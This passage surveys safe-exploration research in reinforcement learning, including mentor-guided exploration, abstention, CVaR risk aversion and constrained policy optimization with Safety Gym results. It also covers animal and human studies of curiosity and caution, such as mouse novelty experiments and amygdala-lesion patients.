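Some theorists have not followed that advice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats AIXI's failure to become optimal under some starting beliefs as a problem that better exploration can alleviate, and Kim and Lee count strong asymptotic optimality among the strongest standards in their field. Their relaxed version of this standard offers little protection, because the argument about the lever still works if the agent's value in the true world stays more than $\varepsilon$ below 1.

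### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the demand for optimality with the requirement that the agent eventually do at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, usually maximizes expected reward according to its current beliefs. When it explores, the mentor chooses the action.

It hands over control with probability

$$\beta = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}$$

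Here $V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information about the world and the mentor's policy that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks the mentor to take over. The fractions in front add up to 1, with half for single steps, a sixth for two-step stretches and a twelfth for three-step stretches. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and Mentee expects 2 bits from one step of mentoring, that term adds $0.5 \times 0.1 \times 2 = 0.1$ to the probability of handing over.

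Information gain, which VIME pays out as a bonus for venturing into unfamiliar situations, here serves as a signal to let somebody else choose. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so $\beta$ falls to zero and the mentor has less and less to do. Cohen and colleagues also prove that

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big[V^{\text{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t})\big] \ge 0$$

with probability 1, so Mentee at least matches the mentor in the end and may do better. The proof requires that Mentee does not become ever more far-sighted, and that the true world and the mentor's real policy are among the possibilities it considers.

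This guarantee makes only the exploration safe, and only if the mentor is safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee could still generalize badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. The formula is also lenient in the same way as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's present position. If Mentee is already in a trap, the mentor would do no better.

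They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 cells. Some cells gave a reward of 1 three times in four, and about a fifth were traps, where an agent that entered would receive −30 on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor. It also earned more than Inq and two weakly optimal agents, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

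Both the mentor and the penalty in the task reward helped keep Mentee safe. Mentee began by treating an unvisited cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so it expected the contents of such a cell to be worth about −7.3 per step. When it pursued reward, it therefore had good reason to stay on the cells that the mentor had shown it were safe.

### Bounds on the chance of catastrophe

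Mentee's guarantee holds only in the limit, and its calculations are impractical in any complicated world. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for a bound on the total chance of catastrophe over a run of $T$ steps. By catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm. At each step the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the chance of avoiding it throughout is the product of the payoffs. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

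$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{mentor}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(\text{agent})$$

Even a small risk per step adds up over a long run, so the researchers want $R_T$ itself, not just its average per step, to go to zero as the run gets longer. They also want the agent to ask on a smaller and smaller share of steps.

In general, it cannot do both. Their counterexample places every situation on a line from 0 to 1, cut into many short sections. Each section has its own correct action, and the agent learns nothing about the others by asking the mentor about one. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent is wrong about half the time in those. If $L$, defined below, is 1 and the payoffs are as steep as that allows, each wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent takes about 450,000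 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The problem becomes solvable when the agent can learn something about the mentor's policy as a whole. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. They also require what they call local generalization:

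$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

In words, if $x'$ resembles $x$, then the mentor's action for $x'$ is nearly as safe in $x$ as the mentor's action for $x$. For example, Plaut and colleagues suggest that 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on two otherwise similar X-rays probably carry similar cancer risks.

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and lowers the weight of any that differs from the mentor's choice. It usually follows this list, but queries the mentor when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the list suggests. Mistakes are rare because of the weighting, and the distance check limits the harm from each. If situations vary along $n$ dimensions, then over $T$ steps regret shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.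 Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps in one dimension give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 queries.

The agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour doesn't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The bound holds simultaneously for every kind of harm that satisfies local generalization. If the mentor avoids running people over, the agent will avoid it nearly as well, even though its own reward doesn't account for pedestrians.

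### Earning reward in a world with traps

An agent that only avoids catastrophe might achieve nothing else. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn reward in worlds with irreversible changes. They compare the agent with a mentor who makes a separate run from the same starting state. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of $T-1$, nearly the maximum.

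Their proof splits regret into two parts. One is how much worse the agent's states are than the mentor's, and the other is how much worse its actions are in the states it reaches. An agent that avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, whatever the catastrophe may be, cannot drift far into worse states, which limits the first part. Under the same kinds of assumption as before, total regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

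$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

In one dimension, the agent then asks about 32,000 questions in a million steps, again leaving out constants and logarithms. In ten dimensions it asks about 530,000, or on more than half of all steps. A realistic description of a robot's surroundings would have far more than ten dimensions.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it needs to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and recognizing unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem. They compare their result with one from 2019 by Kosoy, whose agent can do better than an imperfect mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Kosoy's result requires finitely many states and possible worlds.

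### Declining to act

When no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) had an agent choose at each step between following an existing policy that works in familiar situations and abstaining for a reward of 0. Following the policy earns a reward of at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. Because the reward changes gradually between similar situations, the possible loss grows with distance from familiar situations.

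An agent that always acts on its first step, as standard algorithms do, can provably have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. If every situation is very unfamiliar, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out whether acting would be beneficial, and no algorithm can ensure that its average regret goes to zero.

Their algorithm abstains in any situation farther than $\ln T$ from the familiar, where $T$ is the number of steps. For a million steps, that distance is about 14. Within that distance, it divides the possible situations into small regions and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. If the situations come from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero, although slowly when there are many dimensions.

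The agent still makes harmful mistakes within that distance, but the limit keeps each one small compared with what the agent can earn over the whole run. Liaw and Plaut point out that a loss in their model is irreparable only for a run of a given length. A loss of a million cancels the most an agent could earn in a million steps, but a longer run could make up for it. An agent can't escape a trap however long the run is, and their guarantee does not cover traps.

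## How animals and people combine curiosity with caution

People also act as if novelty were a reward. In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, the learning model that best matched people's choices gave unfamiliar options a higher starting value than familiar ones, which is effectively a novelty bonus. Novelty usually makes animals and people cautious too. A mouse that finds a strange object approaches it, retreats and approaches again. Experiments on rodents and on a few people with brain damage suggest that this caution can weaken greatly while curiosity remains.

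### Giving the worst outcomes more weight

The delivery robot took the longer route once it judged routes by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. If $q_u$ is the outcome that marks off the worst fraction $u$ of cases, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u\,du$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, so the agent is risk-neutral. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, only the worst possible outcome counts.

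With 5 units of novelty still to come, the curious agent valued the ledge at 5.5 and the room at 5.1, so it stepped out. The 5.5 is an average of 6 if the ledge holds and 1 in the one case in ten where the agent falls for good. In the worst half of cases, however, one in five is a fall. The average over those cases is 5, so an agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ stays in the room. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, the ledge scores

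$$\frac{0.1 \times 1 + (\alpha - 0.1)\times 6}{\alpha} = 6 - \frac{0.5}{\alpha}$$

This is less than 5.1 when $\alpha$ is below about 0.56, so fairly mild risk aversion is enough to keep the agent off the ledge.

In effect, CVaR multiplies the probability of the worst outcome by $1/\alpha$. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ that faces a 10% risk of falling makes the same choice as a risk-neutral agent that wrongly believes the risk is 20%.

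CVaR also can't keep an agent off the ledge when little novelty remains. Once the remaining novelty is below 0.9, staying in the room is worth less than 1, which is what the agent gets even if it falls. The agent then steps onto the ledge whatever its $\alpha$, because risk aversion only changes how much losses count, and under this reward falling is no longer a loss compared with staying.

In *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits*, Lin and Dolan (2024) tested whether CVaR describes people's choices. Participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards and saw a card from each deck after every choice, so they had no need to explore. In half the blocks, the decks had the same average but one was more variable. In two separate groups, of 79 and 91 people, the best-fitting model learned the spread of values in each deck and judged the deck by the average of the lower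 or upper part of that spread.

People more prone to rumination, or dwelling on their troubles, tended to avoid the more variable deck. The correlation was about −0.23 in both groups, so rumination accounted for only about 5% of the variation between people. Participants also chose the variable deck more often when both decks were good than when both were poor.

### Mice and an unfamiliar object

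In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction* (2022), Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues let 26 mice get used to an open arena and then placed an unfamiliar object in it. A camera tracked each mouse's nose and tail. In the first ten minutes, every mouse approached the object nose first with its tail behind it, a posture the researchers interpret as risk assessment. Some mice later relaxed and let their tails come close to the object, while others never did.

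These differences between mice were stable. The time a mouse spent near the object on the first day correlated at 0.87 with the time it spent there on the second, but was hardly related to the time it had spent in the same area before the object was placed there.

The researchers also gave nine mice an object they already knew but did not expect to find in the arena. These mice began with the same cautious approach but relaxed much sooner. Surprise was apparently enough to make the mice inspect an object, and unfamiliarity kept them cautious for longer.

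Part of this caution seems to depend on neurons that release dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Mice that kept away from the object released more dopamine there. When Akiti and colleagues destroyed these neurons in 17 mice, the animals still approached cautiously at first, but more of them later exposed their tails than in a comparison group of 17.

Akiti and colleagues suggest that the dopamine signal provides an initial guess of how threatening an object is, based on how intense it looks or sounds, and that experience then corrects this guess. They argue that animals need such a starting point because learning about threats only from pain, injury and death would be too harmful. A robot that gives no weight to crashes until it has crashed lacks this initial guess.

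The animal's initial guess resembles the potentials that designers can add to a reward without changing which policy is best. It influences early behaviour, but if the animal keeps investigating, the guess should stop mattering once the animal has learned the truth.

### A model of curiosity and caution

Shen and Dayan used the same 26 mice to build their model of exploration. They sorted the animals into three groups:

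| Group | Mice | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | 12 | Cautious visits, then frequent confident visits, then fewer |
| Intermediate | 5 | Cautious visits, then confident visits with no later decline |
| Timid | 9 | Cautious visits only, which became less frequent |

The simulated mouse can stay in a nest or visit the object, either cautiously or confidently, for two to four steps at a time. A visit is confident if the tail is at some point closer to the object than the nose is. Confident visits provide more exploration reward but make escape less likely if a predator appears.

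The exploration reward comes from a pool of curiosity, $G$, which starts at $G_0$. Each step at the object pays $\omega G$ and uses up the same amount, while the pool refills at a constant rate $f$:

$$G_{t+1} = \min\{(1-\omega)\,G_t + f,\; G_0\}$$

For a confident visit, $\omega$ is $1.1/G_0$, and for a cautious one it is 11% lower. The first confident step with a full pool therefore gives every mouse a reward of 1.1, and the reward fades more slowly when the pool is larger. If the pool doesn't refill, ten confident steps reduce the reward to 0.34 for a pool that started at 10, and to 0.62 for one that started at 20. Like a novelty bonus, the reward falls as the object becomes familiar, but it recovers while the mouse stays away. Shen and Dayan attribute the recovery to forgetting, or to a belief that the object may have changed.

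The model also assumes that the mouse expects a predator, although the arena contained none. The longer it stays at the object, the more likely it thinks a predator is to detect it. After $\tau$ steps, the chance of detection is

$$h_\tau = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{\tau}(1-\theta_j)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the additional risk at step $j$, and $\theta_1 = 0$. The mouse does not know these risks, so it has a probability distribution for each one, described by two counts, $a_j$ and $b_j$. Its estimate of $\theta_j$ is $a_j/(a_j+b_j)$. Whenever it completes a visit of $\tau$ steps without meeting a predator, it adds 1 to $b_j$ for every step up to $\tau$.

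The larger a mouse's counts, the more slowly its estimates change. Suppose two mice both estimate $\theta_2$ at 25%, one with counts of 1 and 3 and the other with counts of 25 and 75. After ten safe two-step visits, the first mouse's estimate has fallen to 7%, while the second mouse's is still 23%. If both estimate $\theta_3$ at 20%, they initially expect a 40% chance of detection on a three-step visit. The ten short visits reduce this to 26% for the first mouse and 38% for the second. Short visits make longer ones seem safer because every long visit begins with the same steps.

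Risk aversion enters when the mouse plans ahead. The value of being in state $s$ with beliefs $b$ is

$$V(s,b) = \max_a\Big[r(s) + \gamma \min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}\xi(s')\,\bar{T}(s,a,s')\,V(s',b')\Big]$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the probability that the mouse expects for each next state $s'$, and $b'$ is its updated belief. The weights $\xi$ can be anything from 0 to $1/\alpha$, as long as the weighted probabilities add up to 1. Taking the minimum puts as much weight as possible on the worst next states, which gives the CVaR of each step. This step-by-step version is easier to compute than the CVaR of the whole return. Using the CVaR of the whole return can also lead an agent to abandon its plan partway through.

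When Shen and Dayan fitted the model to each animal, it reproduced most of the differences between the groups. The average estimate of $\theta_2$ was between 22% and 28% in all three groups, so every mouse began with cautious visits. Brave mice expected little extra danger from longer visits and revised their beliefs quickly, so after a few safe visits they stayed longer and approached confidently. Later, as the pool ran down, they visited less often. Timid mice expected the danger to rise steeply, held that belief firmly and had lower values of $\alpha$.

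Shen and Dayan fitted nine adjustable parameters to only four or five summary figures for each mouse, so the fit is less impressive than it sounds. The model also cannot reproduce the visits that got shorter over time in a few animals. It shows that curiosity and caution could produce this behaviour, but other combinations of mechanisms might do so too.

### How caution preserves a mistake

The object was harmless, but a timid mouse had little chance to find that out. It made only short visits, so it learned nothing about the extra danger of staying longer, and because its beliefs were firm, it was slow to learn that even the short visits were safe. Each visit also used up some of its curiosity. In the model, that curiosity runs low before the mouse's estimate of the danger has fallen far enough, and from then on the mouse mostly stays in the nest. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring.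 The greedy agent that gave up on the better lever had the same problem.

Akiti and colleagues explain persistent avoidance differently. In their model, a mouse's expectation of threat near the object rises over its first visits and would later fall to zero. But if the expectation passes a threshold while rising, the mouse stops approaching and learns nothing more, so the avoidance lasts. Shen and Dayan's model predicts instead that even timid mice will eventually approach with confidence, because their curiosity recovers and every further visit is safe. It also implies that forcing a mouse to stay near the object would speed up this change. The change could take a very long time, and the experiment was too short to show which model's prediction is right.

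Too much caution can also keep an animal from getting food. *‘Fearful-place’ coding in the amygdala-hippocampal network* describes four hungry rats that left a nest to fetch food pellets. With nothing in the way, they succeeded every time. When a robot surged towards them as they neared the pellet, they fled, and they got the food in only 3.6% of attempts. Fleeing would be sensible if the robot were a real predator, but a rat that never tests whether the robot is dangerous misses the food even when it is harmless.

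But an animal can sometimes stay safe without giving up information. Shen and Dayan cite studies in which fish from waters with many predators inspected predators more often than other fish did, but from farther away. They also suggest that a group may benefit from having both bold and timid members, since the timid ones can learn by watching what happens to the bold ones.

### Expecting danger and disliking it

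Shen and Dayan could not tell whether a timid mouse expected more danger or was more averse to it, because the planning formula multiplies the expected probability $\bar{T}$ by the weight $\xi$. A higher value of either can have the same effect on the mouse's choice, as with the two agents at the ledge.

Shen and Dayan report that a version of their model in which every mouse was risk-neutral fitted the data equally well, as long as expectations could vary. A version in which only $\alpha$ varied did not, because it could not explain why some mice were comfortable with three-step visits but not with four-step ones. The mice's behaviour is therefore evidence that their expectations differed, but not that their risk aversion did.

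The model also gave higher values of $\alpha$ to mice that met a familiar object than to brave mice that met an unfamiliar one, which would be odd if $\alpha$ were a fixed trait. A mouse's boldness may also come from strong motivation instead of weak fear. *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia* makes this point about wild rats that showed no fear of new things in one experiment, perhaps because they badly wanted the food.

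An experiment with a real but limited danger could separate the two explanations. Suppose both agents beside the ledge watched a thousand other agents step onto it, and a hundred fell. The agent that had believed in a 20% risk would lower its estimate to 10% and step out, while the agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ would learn nothing new and stay in the room. Nothing ever attacked the mice, however, so their experience could only make them less afraid.

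### People with less caution

The amygdala, a small structure on each side of the brain, is involved in responses to threats. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, can destroy it on both sides. In *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, Korn, Vunder and colleagues (2017) had identical twins with this damage and seventeen healthy women of about the same age play a computer game against a virtual predator.

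Players moved around a grid to collect tokens worth money while a predator slept in one corner. The predator could wake at any moment, and a player it caught lost all the tokens from that round. The opposite corner was safe. Players had more to lose as they collected more tokens, so the healthy women spent more time near the safe corner as a round went on. The twins did this less, and they collected more tokens as a round went on. Yet they did not have significantly more or fewer tokens left at the end of the rounds than the healthy women.

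A simplified version of the game shows how this can happen. Suppose that fetching one more token carries a 10% risk of losing everything. A player who already holds $n$ tokens will have $0.9(n+1)$ on average after the trip, so fetching another is worthwhile until $n$ reaches 9. A player with $\alpha = 0.5$ treats the risk as 20% and stops at 4. Players who make mistakes near the break-even point lose few tokens on average. Going out with 12 tokens loses 0.3 on average, and staying in with 6 gives up the same amount. Bold and careful players can therefore finish with similar totals, although the bold player's result varies more from round to round.

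The penalty for capture was also small, because a captured player lost only the tokens from one of 240 rounds. If the first capture had ended the game, the twins could have lost far more by being bold.

Two patients are too few to establish much, but Korn and colleagues found a similar pattern in 59 healthy volunteers. Those who took a single dose of lorazepam, an anxiety drug, were less cautious than those who took a placebo, again with no clear difference in the tokens they kept. Both groups reacted equally fast when the predator woke, so drowsiness is an unlikely explanation.

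The twins did not seem to underestimate the danger. If anything, they estimated a higher chance that the most dangerous predator would wake than the healthy women did. This suggests that they gave the danger less weight in their choices. The mouse data could not distinguish this explanation from lower expectations of danger.

A later experiment makes the result harder to interpret. Bach, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior*, tested one of the twins on a game that measured separately whether players left safety and how quickly they came back. Her decisions to leave were normal, but she returned more slowly than 90% of the healthy players. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a neighbouring structure, were the ones who took more risks when they had a lot to lose. The twins may therefore have spent less time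 in safety in the earlier game partly because they were slow to return. *The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape*, a study of rodents and of South African patients with the same disease, also links the amygdala to quick retreat.

### Patient S.M.

A woman known as S.M. has lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues took her to an exotic pet shop. She had told them for years that she hated snakes and tried to avoid them, but she went straight to the snakes and held one for more than three minutes, stroking its scales and touching its tongue. She never rated her fear above 2 out of 10. She asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger snakes, although an employee kept telling her that they were not safe and could bite. The researchers also had to stop her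 from touching a tarantula. When they asked why she wanted to touch something she knew was dangerous, she said she was overcome with "curiosity".

She behaved similarly in a haunted house, where she led a group of strangers through the dark and poked one of the actors in the head because she was curious how it would feel. She has normal intelligence and feels other emotions. She could also say that most people would find a frightening film scary.

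S.M. is the closest case here to novelty-seeking without risk sensitivity. She knew that the snakes could bite, but knowing this did not stop her. A warning would not help an agent like this, because the agent already has the information and gives it too little weight.

Her history suggests that this can be dangerous outside a game. People have held her up at knifepoint and gunpoint, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. Feinstein and colleagues think her difficulty in detecting threats and learning to avoid them very probably contributed. But she also lives in a poor, high-crime area, so nobody can say how many of these events would have happened anyway.

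### What else the lesions change

Experiments on rats support the link between the amygdala and caution, and some use real pain instead of virtual predators. *The Risky Closed Economy* describes an experiment in which rats could get food by pressing a lever near their nest or one farther away. When the researchers began giving electric shocks in the feeding area, healthy rats switched to the nearer, safer lever. Rats with amygdala damage that had preferred the farther lever kept using it.

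The failure to switch in *The Risky Closed Economy* is consistent with a loss of caution, but a rat that only had trouble changing its habits would also have failed to switch.

Damage to the amygdala may also remove a restraint broader than fear. *When scientific paradigms lead to tunnel vision* (Paré and Quirk, 2017) discusses rats that foraged near a mechanical predator with snapping jaws. Rats with an inactive amygdala ignored the predator, as if they had become fearless. But in healthy rats, most of the recorded neurons in one part of the amygdala went nearly silent close to the predator, even as the rats ran away. The neurons' activity followed the rats' movements instead of the threat. Paré and Quirk propose that the amygdala restrains animals from engaging with things, whether or not they are dangerous. They point out that monkeys with amygdala damage attend to everything around them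 and eat objects that are not food.

If they are right, the damage may have increased S.M.'s urge to approach things as well as reducing her fear, so her urge to touch the snakes may not be ordinary curiosity. Her case would then not show what happens when only caution is missing.

More recent recordings support the older view. In *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let rats choose between a preferred food location and a standard one while a robotic predator threatened them. The rats shifted to the safer option, and neurons in the same part of the amygdala responded mainly to the predator. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, and the role of these neurons is still disputed.

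Amygdala damage can also affect how people treat others. According to *The Amygdala and Politics*, patients with Urbach–Wiethe disease and damage to this part of the amygdala were less generous than healthy people, and their generosity fell more steeply as they felt less close to the recipient. A single brain injury may weaken both a person's caution about their own safety and their concern for others, although these are separate parts of a machine's design.

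## Adding caution as a penalty or a cost budget

A designer can give a curious agent some caution by subtracting a penalty for harm from its reward. If $c$ is the harm done at each step, which researchers call the cost, the reward becomes

$$r = r_e + \beta r_i - \lambda c$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent will give up to avoid one unit of harm. The designer decides what counts as harm, so $c$ can include an injured pedestrian even if the injury does not lower the robot's reward. CVaR applied to the agent's own outcomes would leave out such an injury.

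### Choosing the weight

Suppose each fall from the ledge has a cost of 1. With 5 units of novelty still to come, the ledge was worth 5.5 and the room 5.1. The risk of falling is 10%, so the penalty lowers the ledge's value to $5.5 - 0.1\lambda$, and the agent stays in the room only if $\lambda > 4$.

For other amounts of remaining novelty $V$, the agent stays when $\lambda > 9 - V$. Early on, when $V$ is 20, it needs no penalty. Once $V$ has fallen to 1, the weight must be more than 8. A weight of 4.5 keeps the agent off the ledge at first but stops working as the agent runs out of other things to explore. If the danger is instead a stone falling on somebody below, the agent loses no novelty in an accident, so the weight must be more than 9 whatever $V$ is.

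A very large weight makes the agent avoid most new things. If $\lambda$ is 1,000, a 0.1% risk of harm cancels a novelty bonus of 1. The range of workable weights can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a smaller safe area. With a weight of 1, the robot earned the reward but incurred very high costs, while with a weight of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

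OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. The designer knows what collision rate is acceptable but not what fine would produce it.

### A budget for harm

Instead of choosing the fine, the designer can choose the acceptable amount of harm. A constrained Markov decision process has a cost function alongside the reward function, and the agent's problem is

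$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, and $d$ is the cost budget. A budget suits a curious agent better than a fixed penalty does. If $J$ includes a novelty bonus, making the bonus a hundred times larger can change which policy is best within the budget, but that policy's expected total cost still cannot exceed $d$.

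Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that designers should keep what an agent must do separate from what it must not do. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a factory robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching it to assemble another. To the objection that constraints only move the difficulty, since someone still has to write the cost function and may leave something out, they reply that methods for learning reward functions from human judgements can learn cost functions too. That would make omissions less likely, but any harm missing from the cost function still wouldn't count against the budget.

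The budget limits only the average cost. Suppose $d$ is 0.05 for the agent beside the ledge. Stepping out has an expected cost of 0.1, so the agent can step out half the time and use exactly the whole budget. This policy is worth 5.3, compared with 5.1 for always staying in the room, so it is the best policy allowed. If 1,000 robots followed it, about 50 would fall and never get back. A budget of zero would prevent this, but it would also rule out every action with any risk of harm, and a robot working near people may have no risk-free actions.

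Ray and colleagues list other constraints, such as limits on the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount, limits on the CVaR of the cost, and separate limits for each state. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a threshold at each step instead of a budget for the total. Most research still limits the expected total cost.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

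The usual way to enforce a budget is to let the penalty change. The weight $\lambda$ is then a Lagrange multiplier, and after each round of training the algorithm sets

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_C(\pi_k) - d)\big\}$$

The weight rises while the agent is over its budget and falls while the agent is under it, at a speed set by the constant $\eta$. Chen and colleagues adjusted $\alpha$ in a similar way to stop a novelty bonus from outweighing the task.

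Suppose $\eta$ is 12 and the agent beside the ledge starts with a weight of zero. It steps out, its expected cost is 0.1, and the weight rises by $12 \times 0.05 = 0.6$. This happens seven times, until the weight is 4.2 and the agent stays in the room. Its cost is now zero, so the weight drops back to 3.6 and the agent steps out again. From then on it alternates between staying in and stepping out, so its average cost is exactly 0.05.

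However, the agent used twice its budget in each of the first seven rounds. Achiam and colleagues point out that this method doesn't guarantee that policies before the final one meet the limit. The algorithm also has to estimate $J_C$ from many runs. If falls are permanent, those runs must take place in a simulator or use up other robots.

The weight can also lag behind changes in the agent's behavior. In the circle task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round, when it learned to run and its costs jumped before the weight could catch up. Achiam and colleagues tried starting the weight at 1,000 for a simpler robot. This kept the robot within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward. *CSPO* (2026) tests whether a new method returns to the limit faster after a violation and fluctuates less around it.

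### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues in 2017, recalculates the weight at every update. It uses recent runs to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change that should add the most reward while keeping the cost within $d$ and altering the policy by no more than a set amount $\delta$. If the cost is already too far over $d$ for any change this small to fix, CPO ignores reward for that update and only reduces the cost.

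Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how badly an exact update of this kind can go wrong:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so with a budget of 25 the bound adds no information once $\epsilon_C$ is above about 0.05. The bound shows that small updates limit how far the cost can exceed the budget, but it would seldom be tight enough to show that people near the robot are safe.

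CPO did better in practice than the bound suggests. In simulations with three kinds of robot, it brought costs almost directly to the limit and held them there, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin, raising the cost of a state by the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe one.

### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and colleagues found the opposite. Their Safety Gym benchmark has 18 constrained environments in which a simulated robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box. On the way it should avoid marked danger zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The robot is a simple point, a car or a four-legged machine called Doggo, and the layout changes in every episode. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the limit was an average of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a policy can count as safe even if one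 step in 40 is unsafe.

The researchers compared CPO with PPO and TRPO, two standard learning algorithms, which they ran both without constraints and with a Lagrange multiplier. These are the averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that unconstrained PPO scores 1:

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
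| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit in almost every environment Ray and colleagues tested. OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as surprisingly better, even though Achiam was an author of both this study and the 2017 CPO study. The comparison is not quite even, because Ray and colleagues left out the predictor that had given CPO its safety margin in the earlier study. They attribute the violations to approximation errors and suggest that the new environments were harder.

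The Lagrangian methods mostly stayed within the limit, but they lost between two-thirds and three-quarters of the return, and nearly all of it with Doggo. PPO with a multiplier had an average return of zero on that robot, even though unconstrained PPO had taught it to walk and reach goals. Adding a constraint may therefore prevent an agent from doing anything useful on a task it could otherwise learn.

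### Results on newer benchmarks

Recent methods give up less reward to stay within the limit. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) tested an algorithm on four navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym. At the end of training, fewer than 0.5% of episodes broke the limit for both the car and the Doggo robot, and returns were close to the best of the competing methods. On a task with a racing car, the algorithm broke the limit less often than two competing methods but earned less reward.

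The car and Doggo both had higher violation rates earlier in training than these final figures. The car's rate fell rapidly early on, while Doggo's became low only towards the end.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on which agents train up to 200 times as fast as on comparable ones, which made it practical to repeat each experiment ten times. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, including new ones such as a task in which a spider-like robot must keep some of its legs off the ground. They compared seven safe learning methods after 500 million steps, again with a limit of 25, and none was best on every task. Learning to be safe remained largely unsolved when agents had to learn from camera images instead of direct readings of positions and distances.

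### Why dangerous states look safe

A slow multiplier is one reason that agents exceed a budget while learning. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that agents also systematically underestimate future costs.

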